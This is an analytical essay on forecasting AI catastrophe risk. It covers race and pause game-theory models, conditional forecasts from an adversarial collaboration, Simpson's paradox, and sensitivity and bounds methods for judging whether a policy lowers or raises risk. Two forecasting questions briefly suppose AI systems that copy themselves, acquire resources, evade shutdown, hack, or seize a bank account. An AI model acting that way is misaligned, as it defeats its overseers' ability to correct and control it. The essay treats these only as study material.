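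Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. With an average detection delay of two years, the same example gives these results:

- If each company thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational companies may either stop at once or race forever.
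- Above 17%, endless racing becomes steadily less likely, and at 50% its probability is at most 4.4% if both companies are in fact rational.

These trust requirements are low because the hazard in the example is enormous. A company has little to lose by stopping when the alternative is almost certain ruin within a few years.

Faster monitoring can discourage companies from stopping before it encourages them to. If each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, stopping at once is an equilibrium when news of whether the rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. When the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When it takes about seven months or less, stopping is an equilibrium again, because a company can stop and expect its rival to follow. In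 *Racing to the Precipice*, information does harm by revealing how close the competition is, whereas here it reveals whether a rival has stopped. A forecaster therefore can't say whether transparency raises or lowers the risk without asking what it reveals and how quickly.

### Low risk sustains a race and high risk rules it out

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. Danger exists only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, and it grows with the gap. Companies can therefore keep developing without risk by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

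Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a constant hazard that would make a race starting level with safety equally valuable:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and companies that start level with each other and with safety never pace permanently.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
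- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race between the two is not.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. If companies can also react to earlier events in the race, low risk forces a permanent race only when they discount the future heavily enough.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at 90% of that speed. A constant hazard of 0.3 therefore guarantees a race in the first case and rules one out in the second. Faster safety research can reduce the danger and also change the response to it.

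In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. When *g* is one half, the discount rate is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit and racing together is worth 0.345. In one example, a company with a small lead would get 0.340 by slowing down temporarily against a rival that always races, so it races too.

Pacing also requires that companies start early enough. If the more advanced company is far ahead of safety, the lost growth and continuing danger while safety catches up outweigh the benefit of waiting, so it keeps racing. In the middle range, secrecy can also prevent pacing, because a company can build a hidden lead before its rival reacts. If we apply their formula to the same example with a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets pacing survive a disclosure delay about seven times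 as long. Above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay.

Both papers assume that companies care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits. Executives who also cared about the deaths a disaster would cause would be more willing to pace. The competing labs in Gan's model also ignore the harm to everyone else when they make their decision.

### What a threshold does to a forecast

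In the example with two equal states, raising *C* from 0.5 to 1.5 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.5 to 1.7 makes a mutual pause possible for the first time. This conflicts with the reasonable assumption that each increase in alarm makes a pause slightly more likely. A response curve fitted to years in which growing concern produced no restraint could fail to predict the change at all.

Thresholds also make it unreliable to forecast from the average value of *C*. Suppose a forecaster gives *C* a 60% chance of being 1, a 30% chance of being 4 and a 10% chance of being 10. The average is 2.8, which falls in the Trust world. If the states have an even chance of coordinating there, the forecast based on the average is 7.5%. Working through the three cases separately gives a different answer.

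| Cost of catastrophe | Probability | Chance of a race | Contribution to the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 9.0 points |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 2.25 points |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

The correct headline forecast is 11.25%. The model narrows the judgement about branch weights, but the even chance of coordination is still a guess, because a model with two stable outcomes doesn't determine how likely each one is. The headline forecast would be 9% if Trust always led to a pause and 13.5% if it always led to a race.

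Crossing a threshold can also make companies race when they would otherwise have held back. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends the danger, but Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if the systems already built remain dangerous after everyone stops. A company then stops only if its growth in profit is no higher than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast further progress raises it and *r* is the discount rate. A higher existing hazard lowers this limit and so prolongs the race, which they call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

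For example, if λ′ is 0.02, *r* is 5% a year and profit grows by 15% a year, an existing hazard of 5% a year gives a limit of 20%, and the company stops. Raising the existing hazard to 15% lowers the limit to 10%, and the company carries on. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing systems also remain dangerous during a pause, but greater danger favours restraint because safety research catches up while companies wait. Whether alarm leads to a pause may therefore depend on whether people believe pausing would make existing systems safer.

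### What the models leave out

Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor and acknowledge that this leaves out domestic politics. An American president, for example, faces an election every four years and may gain more from a visible lead in AI than from a treaty whose benefits arrive later. The models of companies leave out boards, investors and employees, any of whom could force a pause or prevent one.

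The paper's evidence that the perceived cost of catastrophe (*C*) is rising consists mainly of open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern among experts and the public, and some of that concern has reached governments. But in the paper's model, the decision to pause or race depends on how high leaders in Washington and Beijing perceive that cost to be. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests that he places a high value on winning (*W*), which would make a pause harder to sustain.

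The four-worlds model also leaves out misperception, because both states know the capability gap and consider catastrophe equally bad. A laggard that wrongly believed it was level with the leader could race when it would have paused had it known the gap, or pause when it would have raced. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about the gap to make a moratorium easier to sustain, in line with *Racing to the Precipice*, but they haven't modelled it.

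Most of these models omit the security risk that monitoring poses to the state being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, cites research by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that they threaten its security. If no inspection regime can do both, states may keep racing even when each would stop if it were sure the other would too.

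Disagreement about the risk itself may be the most serious omission. Suppose two governments both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that the threshold in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is 10%. If one puts the probability of doom at 8% and the other at 14%, their average of 11% is above the threshold, but the first will still race whatever the other does, and the second will then race too. Raising the first government's estimate to 11% would make a pause possible, but raising only the second's, even to 30%, would not.

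## What forecasters' conditional estimates reveal about the effect of policy

Some important numbers in game theory are matters of judgement, such as the chance that two governments coordinate when a pause and a race are both stable. Researchers can ask forecasters for such numbers directly, including how likely a policy is and how dangerous AI would be with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked questions of this kind in 2023. The answers show what forecasters expect to see alongside a policy, but much less about whether the policy itself lowers or raises the risk.

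### An eight-week collaboration between opponents

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections) and two subject experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

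Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political reaction to AI, which was growing quickly after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had not really included regulation in their original model. Readers could not have known from the number that this participant's first estimate was closer to a no-response baseline than to a headline probability.

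The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The institute tested 37 questions drawn from about 250 ideas, and all but one would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated the chance that an event would happen and the risk of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then used those two numbers and each participant's overall estimate to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen.

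### Five questions about policy

Five of the questions were about government action on AI. Two used a list of 12 ideas for US policy by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The table gives group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned group | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if not | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
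| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 21.8% | −1.5% |
| US implements at least four of the 12 ideas | 65% | 15% | 20% | 22.9% | −7.1% |
| US implements at least five of the 12 ideas | 36% | 50% | 18% | 27.8% | 0.05% |
| AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22.2% | −0.9% |
| US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% | −0.03% |

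For the last column, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how much closer, on average, learning the answer would bring each pair. The figure is for the median pair, and a negative number means the answer would push the two further apart. One of the best of the 37 questions was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but it removed only about 5% of the disagreement. The five policy questions removed almost none, and four of them would have widened it.

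The widening comes partly from the method, which uses a compromise between the two participants' probabilities for the event. The sceptics thought the policies less likely than the concerned participants did, except on the question about five ideas. The compromise therefore usually gives worlds without the policy more weight than the concerned participants gave them, and the concerned participants are more worried in those worlds.

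The sceptics' estimates barely changed with policy. Their median was 0.09% or 0.10% with each of the five policies, and between 0.10% and 0.14% without it. But the two groups mostly agreed that policy would lower the risk. All 11 concerned participants and six of the sceptics gave a lower risk if the US implemented five of the ideas, and the other five sceptics gave the same risk. The pause divided opinion slightly more. Seven of the eight concerned participants who answered gave a lower risk with a pause, while two sceptics gave a lower risk, two a higher one and five the same. People whose estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold may therefore still agree on whether a policy raises or lowers it.

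Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The US can't implement five of the 12 ideas without implementing four, yet the sceptics' median probability was 15% for four and 50% for five. The second question had a slightly later deadline and was one of the four that participants spent an hour on, which may explain the gap but gives little reason to trust the ten-minute answers. The concerned group's answers also changed direction on a question about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, their median risk was 37% if the disasters happened. After an hour, a partly different set of participants gave a median of 17%, below the figure for a world without the disasters. Perhaps they had thought more about how governments would react, but individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

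Policy matters to the disagreement about AI risk, even though the numbers in the table are small. Rosenberg and colleagues list the adequacy of society's response as one of four main areas of written disagreement. Sceptics expected people to react to danger like an immune system, while concerned participants expected regulation to arrive only after incidents. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, because of coordinated decisions, cost or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%.

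Participants mostly argued about whether responses would be adequate, and rarely about whether they could backfire. One concerned participant warned that if people expected AI to have a huge economic impact, countries would see it as a strategic advantage and find it harder to coordinate. None of the 37 questions covered a national crash programme. The closest was about a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 40% if such a war happened and 18.9% if it didn't.

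### Why the risk given a treaty is not the effect of a treaty

Participants in the study estimated the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". They could take this to mean the effect of the event with everything else equal, or the risk in the kind of world where the event happens. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took it the second way, so they say they can't tell whether participants thought a given policy would be good or bad in itself. For example, new regulations might reduce the risk, but a government passing them could also be a sign that AI had become alarming.

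The second kind of estimate can be a misleading measure of a treaty's effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. A treaty would lower the risk in either case, but governments are much more likely to sign one if AI is dangerous.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a treaty | 50% | 5% |
| Risk with a treaty | 40% | 4% |
| Chance that governments sign | 80% | 10% |

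Governments sign in 45% of cases overall. If they sign, the chance that the world is dangerous is 0.40/0.45, or 89%, so the risk given a treaty is 0.89 × 40% + 0.11 × 4% = 36%. If they don't sign, the chance that the world is dangerous is only 18%, and the risk is about 13%. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the treaty raises the risk by 23 percentage points, when it lowers the risk in every world. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

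In the worlds where governments sign a treaty, the average risk would have been 45% without it, so the treaty lowers the risk there by 9 points. The other part of the gap arises because those worlds were already about 32 points riskier than the worlds where governments don't sign.

The headline probability is still sound. Weighting 36% and 13% by the chances of a treaty and no treaty gives 23.5%, which is correct.

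Even a weak link between danger and treaties is enough to hide a treaty's benefit. If governments signed in 17% of dangerous worlds instead of 80%, and still in 10% of safe ones, the risk would be about 27% with or without a treaty, so the treaty would appear to do nothing. Garekar expects that serious cooperation will have to wait for major incidents, which implies a much stronger link.

Another of the study's questions asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems, voluntarily or because a regulator made them, after it had sought power, for example by hacking or by taking control of a bank account. The concerned group's median risk was 30% if this happened and 17.8% if it didn't. Nine of the 11 sceptics also gave a higher risk if it happened, and none gave a lower one. The forecasters were probably worried by the behaviour that led to the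 shutdown, rather than thinking that shutting down a misbehaving system was a mistake.

The error can also make a harmful policy look good. Suppose a badly designed treaty raises the risk from 50% to 55% in the dangerous world and from 5% to 6% in the safe one, and governments sign it in 10% of dangerous worlds and 80% of safe ones, perhaps because the safe worlds are those where rivals trust each other. The risk is then 11% with the treaty and 42% without it. For the same reason, the concerned group's estimate of a 9% risk with a pause doesn't show that a pause would more than halve the danger. A world that agrees on an enforced pause by 2030 probably has unusually cooperative governments, which would lower the risk in many other ways.

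Timing also complicates these estimates. If a treaty were signed in 2040, forecasters would know that no catastrophe had happened before then, which would make the world look safer for reasons unrelated to the treaty. One concerned participant, reasoning the same way, would become less worried if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, because such growth would imply that extremely capable AI existed and had not killed everyone.

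### How to ask about the effect

A better question makes the policy depend on something unrelated to the danger. For example, a survey could ask, "Suppose the US Senate votes on an AI treaty with China in 2028, and one senator's illness decides the result. What is the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if the treaty passes, and if it fails?" The world is the same in both cases until the vote, so the result is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. In the example above, a forecaster who thought the two worlds equally likely at the time of the vote would answer 22% and 27.5%, and the difference would be the effect of the treaty.

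Alternatively, the institute could ask about dangerous and safe worlds separately and combine the answers itself. A forecaster would give the six numbers in the treaty table, plus the chance that the world is dangerous. This takes longer but shows where the effect comes from. It also gives the average effect to include in a headline forecast. A 45% chance of a treaty times a 9-point reduction is about 4 points, which is the difference between the 27.5% no-response baseline and the 23.5% headline forecast.

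A question should hold constant only what is already settled when governments act. If forecasters had to assume that AI advances at the same speed with and without a pause, their estimates would leave out the main way a pause could help. The question should also specify whether the alternative to a pause is a race or no response.

Even a well-worded question can hide disagreement about whether the treaty would raise or lower the risk. If it asks only for the risk with the treaty and the risk without it, possible harms and benefits may cancel out in the answers. The institute could ask for the chance that the treaty raises the risk, and then for the size of the effect in each direction, which would produce a distribution covering both increases and decreases in risk.

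Nobody can directly check a forecast of a policy's effect, because if the Senate rejects an AI treaty, for example, we don't find out what would have happened if it had passed. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that conditional forecasts lack clear feedback and that there is little evidence on whether people are good at them. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, is a partial solution. When researchers tested it on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. It is less clear whether it would work for AI treaties, since it would reward forecasters who share a mistaken assumption.

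### Whether governments should use the numbers at all

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They cite the lack of base rates and theory, and also argue that a track record can't show who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates rare dangers. Even with the logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that happens, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. With the Brier score it would take about a trillion.

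If that is right, it applies more strongly to the effect of policy. The sceptics' median risk was 0.12% if the US and China didn't join a common AI safety body and 0.10% if they did. No realistic track record could show whether a forecaster can tell those two probabilities apart. The concerned group's estimates are too high to face this objection, but the lack of comparable past events affects them just as much.

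Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject, and that a guess about extinction doesn't provide one. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but they left the argument for that claim to a later essay.

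In a comment on the essay, a reader named Englander replied that if nobody can reliably estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He concluded only that unreliable forecasts don't settle whether governments should restrict AI. He also suggested a second test, that a policy should do more good than harm if the risk is high. An incident-reporting rule could pass both tests. A long pause might be the best policy if the risk is high, but it would fail the first test because it would have large downsides if the risk were negligible.

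Englander's objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which may be a good reason for a government to hold back while the evidence is poor, but it isn't evidence that restrictions are dangerous. The claim that a policy raises the risk is a forecast, just like the claim that it lowers the risk, so it needs a mechanism and some reason to think the harm will outweigh the benefits.

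Another reader of the essay doubted that AI risk has a meaningful baseline. With climate change, forecasters can separate business as usual from efforts to cut emissions. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so a forecast that assumes no safety effort describes a world that could never exist. This is a good objection to a baseline without any safety work, but a weaker one to the no-response baseline, which leaves out only policy responses and keeps ordinary product safety. Some work is motivated by both policy and product safety, and a forecaster would have to decide how to count it. Comparing two specific policies directly avoids the problem.

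Forecasters can also express ignorance without choosing a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. In its example, if you know that one face of a die has a star and that three others might, your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6 and its "plausibility" is 4/6. Belief counts only what the evidence supports, while plausibility counts everything the evidence doesn't rule out.

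The same method can describe a response that might lower or raise the risk. Suppose the earlier response, which either halves or doubles the odds of catastrophe, is applied to a 20% baseline. A forecaster's evidence gives 40% support to the response lowering the risk and 20% to it raising the risk, and leaves the remaining 40% unassigned. The belief in harm is then 20% and its plausibility is 60%, so the headline probability lies between 15.6% and 24.4%. The break-even probability of harm is 40%, the midpoint of the forecaster's 20% to 60% range, so the forecaster can't say whether the response lowers or raises the risk on average. A single headline figure of 20% would wrongly suggest that the forecaster had found the response to have no effect.

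## Testing how far a forecast depends on the sign of the response

A forecaster who can't tell whether a policy response will lower or raise the risk can still test how much the forecast depends on the answer. The five-step test below works on any forecast that has a no-response baseline and an assumption about a response. Suppose a forecaster puts the baseline risk of catastrophe at 20%, expects governments to sign an AI treaty, assumes the treaty will halve the odds of catastrophe, and reports 11.1%. This example and all the calculations below are illustrative, except for results from named sources.

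### Steps 1 and 2: vary the chance of harm and find the break-even point

Step 1 keeps the size of the effect fixed and varies only its direction. If the treaty backfires, it doubles the odds and the risk is 33.3%. With a probability *h* of harm, the headline is

11.1% + *h* × 22.2 points

The forecast rises from 11.1% if the treaty cannot cause harm to 33.3% if it is certain to. The forecaster reported 11.1%, so any doubt about whether the treaty would lower the risk can only raise the forecast.

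Step 2 finds the break-even probability of harm, *h*\*, at which the treaty leaves the headline at the baseline. Suppose a response either divides the odds by *k* or multiplies them by *k*, and the baseline is *p*. Then the risk changes by these amounts:

- fall if it helps = p(1 − p)(k − 1)/(k − (k − 1)p)
- rise if it harms = p(1 − p)(k − 1)/(1 + (k − 1)p)

At the break-even point, *h* times the rise equals (1 − *h*) times the fall. The numerators are the same and cancel, which leaves

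h\* = (1 + (k − 1)p)/(k + 1)

| Baseline | Odds halved or doubled | Divided or multiplied by 4 | Divided or multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 23% | 13% |
| 20% | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 75% | 58% | 65% | 70% |

The break-even probability always lies between 50% and the baseline. It is close to 50% for a very weak response, because the curve that converts odds to probability is nearly straight over a small step. It is close to the baseline for a very strong response, because if a response is powerful enough to settle the outcome, catastrophe happens only if the response backfires. Such a response lowers the risk only if it is less likely to backfire than catastrophe was to happen without it.

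Often the forecaster doesn't need an exact value of *h*. Someone with a 20% baseline can conclude that the treaty lowers the risk if they put the chance of harm between 10% and 30%, but not if they put it between 30% and 50%. The threshold also depends on the baseline, so people who agree about the treaty but have different baselines may disagree about its average effect.

### Step 3: let help and harm differ in size

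There is no particular reason for a failed treaty to do as much damage as a successful one does good. The general formula uses the two changes in percentage points:

h\* = fall if it helps/(fall if it helps + rise if it harms)

The treaty's break-even point has the same form as the break-even chance of breakdown for a pause. If the treaty still halves the odds of catastrophe when it helps, the risk falls by 8.9 percentage points from the 20% baseline, and the break-even point depends on how much the treaty raises the risk when it backfires.

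| If it harms, the odds are multiplied by | Risk if it harms | Break-even probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 23.8% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 27.3% | 55% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 40% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 23% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 15% |

If the treaty has a 30% chance of doing harm, it lowers the average risk unless a bad outcome multiplies the odds of catastrophe by more than 2.75. Critics and supporters can then argue about whether the harm would be that large. A critic who fears a war over a broken treaty may well expect it to be, but one who is worried about wasted diplomatic effort would have little reason to.

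The treaty might also do nothing. This possibility brings the headline closer to the baseline but doesn't change the break-even point, as long as the forecaster measures the chance of harm only among cases where the treaty has an effect.

### Step 4: check whether several responses share a sign

Governments will probably respond to AI in more than one way. Suppose they sign a treaty, start a national AI project and make companies disclose their research, and each has an even chance of halving or doubling the odds of catastrophe. Any one of them alone would raise the forecast from 20% to 22.2%. The combined effect of all three depends on whether they tend to succeed and fail together.

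| Harmful responses | Risk | Chance if the signs are independent | Chance if all three share a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 11.1% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Two | 33.3% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three | 66.7% | 12.5% | 50% |
| **Headline** | | **25.4%** | **34.8%** |

Relations between rival powers could give the responses a common sign, so that they all lower the risk or all raise it. If the United States and China trust each other enough to allow inspections, both may keep to the treaty, a national project can admit foreign observers, and disclosure reassures everyone. If they are hostile, each may use the treaty as cover for secret work, see the other's national project as a bid for dominance, and use disclosed research to catch up. How fast safety researchers learn could also give the responses a common sign. In Gan's takeoff model, it determines whether extra time lowers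 the risk.

The link doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose relations are equally likely to be good or bad, and each response has an 80% chance of helping if relations are good and a 20% chance if they are bad. The headline forecast is then 28.8%.

Checking each response separately can therefore give the wrong answer about the whole set. If each response has a 35% chance of harm, each passes the test and, on its own, lowers the risk to 18.9%. All three together lower it to 16.6% if their signs are independent, but raise it to 25.3% if they share one. Three responses with a shared sign act like a single response that divides or multiplies the odds by eight. The formula then gives a break-even probability of 27%, compared with about 41% for independent signs.

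A link between the signs of responses can also lower the forecast. Two responses that always have opposite signs cancel out and leave the forecast at 20%, whereas two independent ones raise it to 24%. A forecaster might expect opposite signs from a treaty and a military build-up if the build-up deters cheating only where the treaty has failed. When the baseline is above 50%, responses that share a sign lower the forecast more than independent ones do. From a baseline of 80%, three independent responses give 74.6%, and three with the same sign give 65.2%.

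### Why one-at-a-time charts can miss the sign

Modellers often use a chart with one bar for each input to show what drives a result. For each bar, they move that input from its lowest to its highest value, keep the others at their central values, and draw the change in the result. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) criticise this practice in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. They calculate that in a model with ten inputs, it leaves over 99.75% of the space of possible input values unexplored.

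The method fails badly when one input determines the direction of another's effect. For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is

20% + 10 points × *r* × *t*

where *r* is the strength of the response, from 0 to 1, and *t* describes relations between rivals, from −1 for full trust to +1 for open hostility. The central values are *r* = 0.5 and *t* = 0. With *t* at 0, changing the strength has no effect, so its bar has no length. The bar for relations runs from 15% to 25%. A reader would conclude that the strength of the response doesn't matter and that the risk stays within that range. In fact a full-strength response can take the risk to anything from 10% to 30%.

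*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) found a similar weakness in a Southern California water plan by changing several assumptions together. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, and did so only when three conditions occurred together: less rain, less of it reaching the aquifers, and unusually large climate effects on imported water. Testing each condition alone, with the other two favourable, would have made the plan look safe.

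Variance-based methods change all the inputs together and divide the variance of the result among them. For an input X and a result Y, modellers usually calculate two indices:

- First-order index = Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y), the share of the variance that learning X alone would remove on average.
- Total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)]/Var(Y), the share that would remain on average if everything except X were known.

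*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains that the two are equal only if X's effect simply adds to the effects of the other inputs. As *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) notes, the difference between them measures how much X interacts with the rest. If every value of *r* and *t* is equally likely, the example gives these results:

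| Input | First-order index | Total index | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the response | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Relations between rivals | 75% | 100% | 25% |

The first-order index for strength is zero, like its bar in the chart, because help and harm cancel out on average. The effect of strength appears only in the total index. Calculating these indices takes little compute for a simple forecast. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes a widely used design in which the number of model runs is the sample size multiplied by two more than the number of inputs. With a sample of 1,000, that is 4,000 runs for the two inputs here and 8,000 for a chain of six premises.

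Neither index shows whether an input raises or lowers the risk. A response that always lowers the risk, but by an uncertain amount, could have a large index, so the modeller still has to look at the runs. The usual decomposition also assumes that inputs are independent, which is a good reason to include a common cause, such as relations between rivals, as an input of its own. If the modeller's ranges exclude the possibility that a response raises the risk, no index will account for it.

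### "Dissolving AI Risk" and a fixed structure

A forecaster can explore uncertainty about a model's inputs thoroughly without changing the model's structure. Froolow's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* does this with Carlsmith's chain of premises, adapted to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI if AGI is invented. Froolow surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. In each of 5,000 simulations, Froolow picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together.

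| Way of summarising the answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Product of the average answers | 18.7% |
| Simple mean of the simulations | Perhaps around 15% |
| Geometric mean of the simulations | 1.6% |

About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Low results are common because one low answer is enough to make the whole product small, however high the others are. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and presents 1.6% as the best estimate.

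The distribution is useful, but the 1.6% figure is a geometric mean, not a headline probability in the sense used here. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1% risk and one with a 49% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, while the geometric mean is 7%. A forecaster who accepted bets at 7% would expect to lose money. On the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, one commenter asked what could justify taking a geometric mean over worlds, and another replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. But combining opinions is a different task from averaging over worlds, and Froolow's simulations blur the two by treating differences between respondents as differences between worlds.

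Froolow repeated the analysis with only the experts' answers, with adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and with a shorter chain of steps. Every version multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all happen. Like Carlsmith's original, these versions have no separate step for a policy response that backfires. The essay mentions one such response, a deliberate slowdown that leaves the world without AI when it needs a cure for a deadly pandemic, but the model doesn't cover that catastrophe.

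Froolow also warns that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose a chain has two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%. The average product is 25% if the steps are independent and 34% if they are always high or low together. Hostile governments could easily make several of Carlsmith's steps more likely at once. Independent draws would then give a mean that is too low, as well as the wrong spread.

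### Step 5: report bounds if no probability of harm is defensible

Some forecasters won't be able to defend any particular value of *h*. Economists have a method for this called partial identification. They work out what follows from the assumptions they can support, and report a range if those assumptions don't determine a single answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) explains the method with an example of missing data. If 30% of the people in a survey don't answer a yes-or-no question, the share of "yes" in the whole population could be anywhere in a range as wide as the missing share, 30 percentage points, because the missing answers could all be "no" or all be "yes".

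The law of total probability gives the same result for a forecast. Suppose governments have an even chance of signing the treaty, and the risk is 20% if they don't. The no-treaty case then contributes 10 percentage points to the overall risk. If the forecaster assumes nothing about the risk with a treaty, that case could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Headline probability |
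|---|---|
| Even chance of a treaty, nothing known about its effect | 10% to 60% |
| The treaty either halves or doubles the odds | 15.6% to 26.7% |
| It is no more likely to harm than to help | 15.6% to 21.1% |
| It cannot do harm | 15.6% |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting results this way, showing what each assumption contributes. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The forecaster gets a single number only by adding the assumption in the last row, the one critics of the treaty would reject.

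Even for policies with plenty of data, the range of estimated effects often leaves the sign open. In *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2015) studied laws on carrying guns in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Under some assumptions, they couldn't tell from the data whether the laws raised or lowered crime. Under others, they found that the laws raised some crimes and lowered others. An AI treaty would be even harder to assess because nobody can observe the outcomes of a proposed new policy, as Manski pointed out in an *Acceptance speech* (2026) for an economics prize.

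Governments still have to choose, and Manski describes two rules that don't need a value of *h*. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. From a 20% baseline, both rules reject the treaty, because signing could raise the risk by 13.3 points, while refusing could forgo a reduction of only 8.9. From an 80% baseline, maximin still rejects the treaty because signing could raise the risk, but minimax regret accepts it because refusing could forgo a reduction of 13.3 points, while signing could raise the risk by only 8.9. Neither rule estimates how likely catastrophe is, and a government with good evidence about *h* should use it.

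In another approach, robust decision making, analysts run a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions that separate success from failure. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. In earlier work, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to a US law that gave insurers a federal guarantee against very large terrorist attacks. Of 17 uncertain inputs, two did most to determine whether the law would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

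The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent uncertainty about a political response, so they assumed that Congress would pay no compensation and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Analysts could draw a similar map for an AI treaty, showing the conditions under which it raises the risk. The table in step 3 is a very small map of this kind.

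### Which conclusions survive either sign

One objection is that a forecast that allows a response to help or harm can justify almost anything. Statisticians have had a similar argument about missing survey answers. Manski recounts that William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a worst-case analysis of them in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the worst-case errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the evidence supports, and that people with different beliefs can at least agree on it.

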